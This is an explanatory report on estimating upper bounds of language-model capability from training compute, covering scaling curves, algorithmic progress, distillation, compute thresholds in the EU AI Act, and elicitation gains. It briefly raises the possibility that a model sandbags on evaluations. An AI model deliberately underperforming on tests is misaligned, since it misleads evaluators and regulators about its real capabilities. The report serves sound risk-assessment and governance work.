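Scaling laws traditionally describe one family of models at a time, meaning models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe, such as Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. A family of three to five sizes is too small for a reliable curve, and a curve for one family does not apply to another. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a way to pool data from different families without training new models.

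Ruan and colleagues began with 77 base models from 21 families and their scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sums of these scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. One sum, close to an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. They interpret the three as general capability, reasoning and programming.

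Within a family, each of these capabilities rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S = θ × log C + ν.

Here C is training compute and S is the list of three capabilities. The numbers θ and ν are the same for every model in a family but differ between families, so they measure how efficiently each family's recipe turns compute into capability. For the first capability, the line explained more than 90% of the variation within each family that had a consistent recipe. Another equation, which is the same for all families, predicts the score on a harder task from S.

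Ruan and colleagues also measure a model's performance by the compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it. If a new model was trained with 3 × 10^22 FLOP and does as well on a task as a Llama 2 model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP would, its training recipe is ten times as efficient as Llama 2's on that task.

To test the method, they fitted it to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of the smallest Llama 2, and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. On several tasks that earlier researchers had thought unpredictable, predictions from the three capabilities were much more accurate than predictions from compute alone. They published their curves in May 2024, and the curves still fitted well when they checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

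Nobody knows θ and ν for a family that has not yet appeared, so an upper bound on S requires a ceiling on the family's efficiency as well as its compute. The estimator could instead run the standard tests on the new model and calculate S directly, but that requires access to the model and assumes that it does not sandbag. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) later refined the approach by putting family differences and hidden capabilities into one statistical model that also calculates the uncertainty of its predictions. These are still predictions of what a model will probably score, whereas an upper bound concerns what the best models could score.

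### Fitting a curve to the top

Zhang and colleagues treat all models with the same pre-training compute as one population, instead of trying to measure each model family's efficiency. They define the capability boundary at that level of compute as the 98th percentile of the population's scores.

Most of the data come from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran the same tests on thousands of open models until March 2025. Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 existing results and tested another 2,400 open models released from April 2024 to March 2026. Nearly all of these are post-trained models, many of them fine-tuned by outsiders. Each model is plotted at the pre-training compute of its base model, so all fine-tuned copies of Llama 3 8B share one value on the horizontal axis. Anyone reading a score off the curve must therefore also enter only pre-training compute, excluding compute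 used for reinforcement learning or by a teacher model.

The curve has the form

q(C) = y0 + L · σ(a + β · log10 C), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t).

The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The floor, y0, is roughly the score of a model too small to do better than guessing, and y0 + L is the ceiling the curve approaches as compute grows. The steepness β cannot be negative, so more compute never lowers the boundary, and the parameter a shifts the curve left or right. In an invented example with a floor of 0.10, a ceiling of 0.70, β = 2 and a midpoint at 10^23 FLOP, the boundary is 0.17 at 10^22 FLOP, 0.40 at 10^23, 0.63 at 10^24 and 0.69 at 10^25.

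Ordinary curve fitting minimises squared errors, which draws the curve into the middle of the points. To make it run along the top, Zhang and colleagues use the pinball loss, a standard tool for estimating percentiles. A score that is r above the curve adds 0.98r to the loss, while one that is r below adds 0.02r, so a score above the curve adds 49 times as much loss as one equally far below.

Simple arithmetic shows why this leads to the 98th percentile. Suppose 100 models have the same compute and five of them lie above the curve. Raising the curve by a small amount d reduces the penalty by 0.98d for each of those five, or 4.9d in total, and increases it by 0.02d for each of the other 95, or 1.9d in total, so the overall penalty falls. When only two models remain above the curve, the reduction and the increase are both 1.96d, and raising the curve further no longer lowers the penalty.

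The pinball loss has a sharp corner at zero, which makes it awkward to minimise, so Zhang and colleagues round the corner off. Under the rounded loss, a model four points below the curve counts as about an eighth of a model above it. Where many models lie just under the curve, this places the fitted curve slightly above the exact 98th percentile, which errs on the side of caution.

Using the highest score at each level of compute has two problems. The maximum of a sample tends to grow with the number of models in it, so compute levels at which people trained more models would seem more capable for that reason alone. A single odd result can also determine the maximum. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 0.83 on a set of hard reasoning tasks and 0.48 on MATH Level 5. The next-best versions of the same base model scored 0.36 and 0.08. Zhang and colleagues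 did not investigate the cause, but they note that independent developers usually reproduce a real improvement, whereas an isolated high score may come from training on the test.

Using a high percentile has a drawback for a safety case, because it would exclude the first model to use a real breakthrough along with the model that cheated.

### The scores at 10^24 FLOP

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP |
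|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Obeying precise instructions, such as a required length or format | 0.828 |
| BBH | Reasoning tasks on which earlier models did badly | 0.700 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 0.563 |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 0.539 |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps about long stories | 0.535 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.424 |

These figures apply only to scores obtained with the leaderboard's testing method. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* describes tests in which the model sees either no worked examples or a few. On a rival leaderboard, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025), models reason in writing before they answer questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA. A model could therefore score above 0.563 on HELM Capabilities without exceeding the boundary on Hugging Face's leaderboard.

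How much post-training raises scores depends on the test. Base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, but they fall far short of it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, where testing only the base model would badly underestimate what it can do after post-training. Zhang and colleagues often found a larger base model scoring below a smaller one, but the top scores after post-training rose steadily with compute.

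When Zhang and colleagues repeated the principal component analysis on the leaderboard's six tests, three components explained about 95% of the variation. Only the first had a boundary that clearly rose with compute, while the other two boundaries were almost flat. Evaluators can therefore infer a good deal from compute about a model's general level, but very little about how uneven its abilities may be. This is a serious limitation when the concern is one dangerous skill, since a developer can specialise a small model in it.

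### Tests on later models

A curve that fits the models used to build it may still not fit later ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided the leaderboard's models into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fitted the curve on each of the first three periods and tested it on the next.

Their measure was the calibration error, the gap between the intended 98% of models on or below the boundary and the actual share, taken within bands of similar compute. They compared the sigmoid with a single fixed score for all models, a separate fixed score for each band, and a flexible curve called a spline. The averages over six benchmarks and three pairs of periods were:

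| Boundary | Error in the period used for fitting | Error in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| One score for all, ignoring compute | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| One score per compute band | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Spline | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Sigmoid | 1.8% | 2.2% |

The sigmoid did best on later models, but only slightly better than the spline, and their pinball losses were practically equal. The comparison with the first row matters more, because it shows that knowing a model's compute improves the bound. The absolute size of the errors is harder to interpret, because in a band with 25 models the share above the boundary can be 0% or 4% but not 2%, so the error is at least two points even if the curve is exactly right.

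On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the coverage error in the next period stayed within two percentage points. An error of two points is large relative to the 2% of models that should exceed the boundary, because it means that either no model exceeded it or 4% did, twice the intended rate. An estimator who uses the curve as a 98% bound for the next few months should claim 96% at most, even on these tests.

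The earlier boundary did worse on MATH Level 5, where later models repeatedly exceeded it more often than the curve allows. The same happened on IFEval, mainly in the first pair of periods. The misses clustered in a few bands at medium and high compute, where a bound is most needed.

The leaderboard's boundary also stayed above the best scores of the 2,400 additional models on every test except MATH Level 5, where several models from new families scored well above it. For the other five tests, this is the best evidence that the curve can remain valid after the quarter in which it was fitted. However, the new models are still open models of moderate size, and many are fine-tuned versions of base models already on the leaderboard.

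### Who the 2% are

A 98% bound leaves a 2% chance that a given model scores above it, but the chance that at least one model does so grows with the number of models. If each of 35 new models independently has a 2% chance of exceeding the bound, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^35, or about 51%. With 100 models it is 87%. Models derived from the same base are not independent, so the true figures are somewhat lower, but a regulator who exempts every model under 10^24 FLOP should still expect some of them to exceed the bound. A bound meant to hold for every exempted model has to use a percentile much higher than the 98th, and there are fewer models from which to estimate a higher percentile.

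The percentile also depends on who is in the sample. For example, 1,000 fine-tuned models with equal compute might include 970 by hobbyists and 30 by professional teams. If every professional model beats every hobbyist one, the 20 models above the 98th percentile are all professional, and a new model by such a team has a two-in-three chance of exceeding the boundary. The real leaderboard is less extreme, but outsiders' fine-tunes make up much of it. In its last period, it had 197 versions of Llama 3 8B and 185 of Qwen2.5 14B. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their boundary describes the models people chose to report and that selection could shift it.

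Contamination, or test questions in the training data, raises scores without raising ability, so it usually makes a bound looser rather than too low. It can also erase the relationship between compute and scores. Hugging Face explains in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that it replaced the leaderboard's first set of tests partly because material from two of them had entered fine-tuning datasets. Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to that older set and found that, by the third period, more compute brought little or no gain on any test except MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro.

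They also looked for contamination in more recent mathematics tests. If scores on two tests both follow sigmoids in compute, the log-odds of one should rise linearly with the log-odds of the other. They suspected AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition whose questions became public in February 2025. Models released after that date scored slightly higher on it than their results on an older mathematics test predicted, but with 90 models the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15).

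### A bound meant to last a year

In the main tests, the curve had to hold only for the following three months. A separate model in the same paper covers the whole span of the data, from 2022 to 2026, and estimates the boundary from parameter count and release date instead of compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, it gives these values:

| Benchmark | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
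| MATH Level 5 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.15 | 0.52 |

MMLU-Pro looks unstable on this evidence mostly because the evidence compares models by parameter count rather than training compute. Training a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP on 2 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP on 15 trillion. As developers trained small models on more text, the scores of 13-billion-parameter models rose even where the boundary for a given amount of compute barely moved. The late figure of 0.52 is close to the 0.563 that the compute curve gives at 10^24 FLOP.

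The same explanation fails for mathematics. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve fitted to the leaderboard's models puts the boundary on MATH Level 5 at 0.539. The boundary for the latest 13-billion-parameter models is 0.94. Unless those models were trained on far more text than 10^24 FLOP allows, people learned to get much higher mathematics scores from similar compute within about a year of the leaderboard's closure. A one-year bound of 0.54 issued in March 2025 would have been much too low.

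How long a bound can last therefore depends on the task and on what the estimator knows about the system. For a test of knowledge and a known amount of compute, the evidence supports using the curve for about a year, with some allowance for drift. If only the parameter count is known, the allowance has to be larger. The rise on MMLU-Pro averages about 0.48 in log-odds a year over the three and three-quarter years of data, which would move a boundary from 0.52 to 0.64 in twelve months. This rate is a rough guide, because the rise may have been uneven and few models represent the earliest dates. For mathematics, no one-year bound much below a perfect score looks defensible.

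Results for the most capable closed models support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to those whose compute is publicly known or estimated. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a selection of GPQA's hardest questions, rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 did not. Mertens and colleagues, however, attribute about three quarters of top performance on MATH Level 5 to compute. The findings probably differ because the studies compare different ranges of models. Mertens and colleagues decompose the scores of the best models from an early and a late period, and on their main benchmark, MMLU-Pro, the top model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the two. Compute matters a great deal over so wide a range. Leading models of the same period differ far less in compute, and training methods or scores already near the maximum can hide its effect.

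### Unseen recipes and larger runs

The boundary shows what developers achieved with the methods they had, so it doesn't reflect a better method until models trained with it are already in use. Zhang and colleagues note that a better method would show up in the next period's results as more models than expected above the old curve.

Differences between today's developers suggest how much a training recipe can change a score. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times as efficiently. By their formula, a factor of 60.5 would raise a score of 40% to about 73%. Some of Microsoft's advantage may come from synthetic training text, and the compute figure excludes the compute used to generate it. Even so, a bound based on that figure would be too low by just as much. If the sample had not included Microsoft's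 models, the remaining data would not have shown that such efficiency was possible.

The remedy is to refit the curve regularly, which doesn't require testing every model. Zhang and colleagues devised a procedure for selecting models that most reduce the curve's uncertainty relative to their size, while still covering the whole range of compute. Testing models with about 20% of the full set's total parameters recovered nearly the same boundary, and on GPQA and MuSR 5% was enough. The procedure also helps an estimator interested in a skill that none of the six benchmarks measures, because finding a boundary for that skill requires new tests on many models.

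Refitting does not help with a training run larger than any in the sample. In all their tests on later periods, Zhang and colleagues compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so they did not test extrapolation. The largest base models that appear often on the leaderboard have about 70 billion parameters. Training one on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The 90-day run on 100,000 chips described earlier would take about 50 times as much.

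The invented curve from above, which has a ceiling of 0.70, shows the danger. A second curve with the same floor, a ceiling of 1.00, a gentler slope and a later midpoint can be chosen to match it to within a percentage point everywhere from 10^21 to 10^23 FLOP, so data from that range could not distinguish the two. But at 10^24 FLOP the first curve gives 0.63 and the second 0.77, and at 10^25 they give 0.69 and 0.95. A bound on a very large run depends more on the ceiling than on any other number, and a sample of smaller runs may barely constrain the ceiling. Anyone who has to extrapolate beyond the sample should refit the curve with the ceiling fixed at a perfect score and use the higher of the two results. If that result is close to 1, training compute gives no useful bound on the test score.

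## How better training methods loosen a compute-based bound

Training methods keep improving after an estimator fits a curve of scores against compute. The same number of FLOP therefore produces a better model each year, and an upper bound based on training compute eventually becomes too low. How soon this happens depends on how fast the methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year.

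### Effective compute

Researchers compare models of different years by converting their training compute into effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this as training compute multiplied by an efficiency gain. The gain is the factor by which a developer with the old methods would have to increase its compute to match the new model. If it grows by a factor g each year, a budget of C FLOP achieves after t years what

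C × g^t

FLOP achieved at the start. The table shows this calculation for two years. The last column assumes the chips and utilisation from the earlier cluster example, at $1.50 an hour.

| g | Gain after two years | What 10^24 FLOP is then worth | FLOP needed to match an old run of 10^25 | Cost of that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | $1.2 million |
| 6 | 36 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^23 | $290,000 |
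| 60 | 3,600 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^21 | $2,900 |

At the start, the run of 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $10 million. If g is 60, the two researchers could afford to match it from scratch two years later with their $20,000, but if g is 3, they would need about $1.1 million.

Mertens and colleagues found a relation between compute and MMLU-Pro scores. Under that relation, a ceiling of 40% would rise in two years to 59% at g = 3, 70% at g = 6 and 92% at g = 60, where g is the factor by which better methods multiply effective compute each year. If the bound assumes ten times as much compute as the system used, better methods would use up that safety margin in 25 months at g = 3, 15 months at g = 6 and 7 months at g = 60.

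### Cheaper access and better performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment achieves more. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and its gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about the same training compute, but Epoch AI notes that the later model scores substantially higher on MMLU. Epoch AI calculates from this pair that efficiency grew by 2× to 5× a year.

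Large investors benefit from better methods too, so they usually reach a new level of performance first, and others follow as the cost falls. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to spread in the same order. Anyone setting a bound on what small developers can train should therefore consider what the leading models can already do and how soon that performance will become affordable.

Pilz and colleagues measure investment in dollars, so their measure of compute efficiency includes cheaper chips as well as better methods. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the compute chips deliver per dollar grows about 1.5× a year. If methods also improve by 3× a year, the effective compute that a fixed dollar budget buys grows 4.5× a year, or about 20× in two years, compared with 9× from better methods alone. A claim that gives the users' budget in dollars therefore becomes outdated sooner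 than one that gives it in FLOP.

Some growth estimates also include spending. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies annual growth factors of 1.5 for chips, 2.5 for investment and 3 for methods, and rounds the product down to 10× a year. An estimator who used this 10× as g in the formula above would wrongly count growth in spending as improvement in methods.

### How researchers estimate the rate

The figure of 3× comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. That is 2.7× a year, which most writers round to 3×. The 95% interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, but a later calculation with updated data widened the interval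 for g, the yearly factor, to between 1.5× and 64×.

Studies of this kind fit an equation that relates performance to compute and date. Epoch AI acknowledges that one such equation falsely assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a critic of that approach, has argued that the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the estimate.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by putting models that had taken different tests on a common scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model received a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, chosen so that a sigmoid of the gap between capability and difficulty came as close as possible to the actual scores. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They then assumed that

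capability = k · ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. All models in a family have the same b, so the slope within the family gives k. Three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, gave an average k of 0.168. Ho and colleagues used this k to calculate b for the leading models of each date, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. A developer using methods a year old would need exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 times as much compute to make up the difference.

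This calculation is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family gives an estimate of 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. The intervals for the three families together run from 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. It takes scores from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks published by the company Artificial Analysis. For each level of the index, it selects the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model had. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date, and the slope gives g for that level. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median over all levels was 16× a year, and an average weighted by the analyst's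 trust in each level was 57× a year, rounded to 60× in the title.

The lines for single levels ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. The steepest started with Grok 3, an xAI model that took an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute, by outside estimates. MIRI itself points out that training did not become ten times more efficient in that week. However, removing Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 from the data lowers the average only to 44× and leaves the median at 16×.

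Ho and colleagues tried much the same method in an appendix. Their results ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, and they considered these results less reliable than their main estimate. MIRI replies that the main estimate relies on only twelve Llama models for k. That is a fair point, but it doesn't make the straight lines more reliable.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

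The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level of performance that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the rise in the best performance that better methods make possible with a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure, because measuring it requires knowing how well old methods would have worked in runs much larger than anyone carried out at the time.

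Mertens and colleagues show how much the measured rate of progress depends on its definition, even within a single set of models. Between the first and last periods of their data, methods shared across the field improved efficiency by a factor of 7.5, or about 3.5× a year. But the least compute a major developer used to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting the score for guessing, fell by a factor of 50. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of almost 8,000. The first figure is an average over models, while the other two depend on the most efficient model at each date. An upper bound has to cover the most efficient model, so an average rate of progress is too low to use for one.

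Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that MIRI's figures exaggerate catch-up progress. Developers increasingly train models with particular benchmarks in mind, and test questions leak into training data over time. Newer models are also more likely to have had reasoning training, which teaches them to write out long chains of thought before they answer. Such a model may need less compute to train but more to run. Shah still agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up.

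Two Alibaba models illustrate his point about reasoning. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B 7.5 months later with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the training compute needed for a given level of performance fell by about 40× a year. But the newer model writes many more tokens per answer, and MIRI found that it costs more to run. Higher inference costs therefore offset some of the saving in training compute. MIRI thinks these costs matter little for catastrophic risk, since even a poorly funded attacker can usually afford them. Shah thinks they matter for tasks at the edge of what current models can do, where inference can be expensive.

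Contamination and training for the test belong in g if the claim is about a benchmark score, because they will raise later scores too. If the claim is about real ability, including them makes g too high and the bound looser than necessary. An estimator who includes reasoning models in g must not add a second allowance for the same extra inference compute.

MIRI and Shah disagreed more in their arguments than in their forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after training with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI predicted that a year later a model could reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. Shah predicted 3 × 10^23, about a thirteenth. MIRI's 80% interval, from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24, contained all of Shah's.

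### Distillation

A developer can also save training compute by distilling a model that someone else has already trained. Epoch AI, in an essay written with policy researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled text model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Counting only DistilBERT's own training compute therefore understates the total compute used to produce it by a factor of more than thirty.

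Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because they wanted to know how much capability comes from a model's own training compute. MIRI included them, arguing that developers will keep using existing models to train new ones. Each choice suits a different bound. A bound on a developer behind the frontier should use a rate that includes distillation, because that developer can distil a better model. A developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from, and as Epoch AI observes, distillation lets developers reproduce existing capabilities with less compute but does not let them reach higher ones with the same compute.

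An estimator can limit the allowance for catch-up by calculating the gains from distillation separately. Suppose a small developer has 10^23 FLOP and g is 60. After two years, the formula gives it an effective budget of 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the best model it can learn from was trained with the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP, much of that gain is unavailable through distillation. The estimator can use the teacher's scores as a ceiling on what distillation contributes, then calculate what the developer could achieve without a teacher, using a frontier rate. The bound is the higher of the two results, plus an allowance for combining distillation with other methods.

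### How much allowance to make

Newer estimates have not narrowed the range much. Tadepalli pooled four estimates to get about 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. He wanted to know how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, so he gave half the weight to the falling price of running open models. This makes his figure a poor substitute for a training rate, though he notes that the training and inference estimates are similar. Epoch AI includes post-training and guesses 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

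| Estimate | What it covers | Central yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, without distillation | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200, around its own forecast of 20 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly inference | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

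The lowest of the four estimates that Tadepalli pooled, about 1.1× a year, comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 study that retrained old kinds of network with and without later inventions. This estimate covers only the improvements that help equally at every size of training run. Most of the gains the study found grow with the size of the run. For instance, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, a rate measured on large models is too high for small ones and may be too low for runs larger than any so far.

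However, the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10^23. They also did not test better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress. Clean or synthetic data may help a small model as much as a large one.

High rates of progress in training methods become implausible over long periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so progress at 10× a year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Epoch AI's own guess is 10× a year, but it finds a gain this large hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are.

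For an upper bound, the estimator needs a high value of g, which loosens the bound more the longer it has to last. Epoch AI's central guess of 10× a year implies a gain of about 3× over six months and 100× over two years. Its upper figure of 50× a year implies about 7× and 2,500×. A bound that expires after six months can therefore include a cautious allowance and still be informative, but a two-year bound on anything except the smallest systems probably cannot. The period starts when the data behind the curve end, even if the estimator publishes the bound months later.

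The right rate of improvement to assume also depends on the task. Recall of rare facts has hardly improved for models of a given size, while mathematics scores have risen so fast that even a one-year allowance is doubtful.

### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, so the Act does not treat every smaller model as safe. But smaller models escape the Act's additional duties unless the Commission designates them, so how well the threshold works still depends on what those models can do.

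Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend using training compute as a first filter to select models for closer examination. They argue that regulators can measure compute early and check it from outside, and that it correlates with capability and risk. They propose using tests of the selected models to help decide what precautions developers take. On this view, a threshold can be useful even if it predicts capability poorly, provided that few dangerous models fall below it.

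In their essay, Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind researchers accept much of this case but argue that changes in training are weakening the filter. When legislators drafted the Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute. Reasoning training has since produced large improvements with little extra compute. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond and 95% on MATH Level 5, while GPT-4o scored 48% and 50%. The researchers estimate that the additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, although OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o. Longer reasoning at inference also contributed to o1's higher scores.

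Distillation creates a bigger gap, because the rules typically count only the student's training. If a student needed 3% of its teacher's training compute, as DistilBERT did, distilling a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Nobody has shown that the ratio holds at that scale, but the example illustrates how a model below the threshold could retain most of the capability of one far above it.

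Synthetic data also complicates the count of training compute. Generating it for phi-4, a Microsoft model, took about 25% as much compute as pre-training. The EU AI Act counts this compute, but the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, did not. The Act does not count the compute used to build reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and neither did the order.

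Regulators could account for better pre-training methods by lowering the threshold from time to time. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't be enough for the other changes, because nobody knows how much capability a FLOP of each kind adds. The essay suggests combining compute with direct tests, or regulating particular uses of AI or whole companies.

The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities adds another difficulty because it refers to the most advanced models of the day. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about 5× a year. A threshold meant to single out the leading models would have to rise with that compute, while one meant to catch every model with some fixed dangerous ability would have to fall by a factor of g each year, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

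An international cap on training runs would need to fall in the same way. *The Closing Window* warns that as methods improve, developers could train dangerous models below the limit on monitored clusters, and eventually on clusters too small to monitor. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics card would be enough. At 40% utilisation, a card capable of 10^14 FLOP per second performs about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. Methods would have to improve by a factor of about 8,000 for that to match a run that takes 10^25 FLOP today. This would take about eight years at 3× a year, five at 6× and a little over two at 60×, if any of these rates lasted that long.

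## What prompting, tools, fine-tuning and more inference compute add

Elicitation can lift a model's scores above the level that its training compute suggests, so an estimator has to add an allowance for it.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A tool may add points on one test and a better prompt on another, which makes the two hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such improvements into training compute. Suppose a model trained with C FLOP reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and a model without the enhancement would need C′ FLOP to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is

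CEG = C′ / C.

If ten times the training compute adds five points to a score and a calculator also adds five points, the calculator's gain is 10. More generally, if each tenfold increase in compute adds s points, an enhancement that adds d points has a gain of 10^(d/s). A calculator that added 2.5 points would have a gain of about 3.2, and one that added ten points would have a gain of 100.

Davidson and colleagues worked only from published results. One of their cases is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, while Toolformer's base model took 1.5 × 10^22, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning took about 10^19 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the base model's training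 compute.

The survey covers five types of enhancement: tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing between several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. These are some of its estimates:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
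| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| A scaffold in which copies of the model divide up the work (LATS) | over 10 on a programming test | none | 80 |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | 1 |

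Most of the gains were above 5 and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. If compute and MMLU-Pro scores are related as Mertens and colleagues found, a gain of 5 would raise a score of 40% to about 54%, and a gain of 20 would raise it to about 65%.

An upper bound should allow for more than the typical gain, however, because an attacker will choose the enhancement that works best on the task at hand. Many of the figures are also only lower bounds on the gain. Toolformer's is "over 20" because it beat the largest model in the comparison, which had 20 times the compute. On the other hand, researchers tend to publish the tests on which their own techniques did well, so a randomly chosen enhancement would probably add less on a randomly chosen test than these figures suggest.

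It is also unclear how enhancements combine. Two enhancements with gains of 10 each would give a combined gain of 100 if they fixed unrelated weaknesses, but might give little more than 10 if they fixed the same one. In the survey, a model fine-tuned on cleaned scientific text had a gain of about 5 on science tests and over 67 on mathematics tests. When its developers also had it answer many times and took the most common answer, the gain was over 6 on science and over 2,000 on mathematics. Eli and Joel, who extended the survey for SaferAI, a risk-assessment organisation, concluded that existing data were too sparse to forecast how gains grow over time. They wanted experiments on combined enhancements and on tests closer to dangerous abilities. Until someone runs those experiments, a cautious estimator multiplies the gains, excluding any already present in the models used to fit the curve.

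The survey predates reasoning training. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and o1 scored 77%, which would correspond to a gain of about 40 if scores on that test responded to compute as MMLU-Pro scores do. This conversion is rough, and the gain includes the effect of o1's longer answers, but it exceeds most of the gains from 2023. Asking a current model to think step by step adds much less than it did in 2023, because the model has already learned to do so. However, users can keep adding inference compute after the developer has finished.

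### Repeated attempts

A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 10^19 FLOP to process 50 million tokens, at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. This is a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in a 10^24 FLOP training run. Users can use this compute in series, for one long attempt in which the model corrects its mistakes, or in parallel, for many separate attempts.

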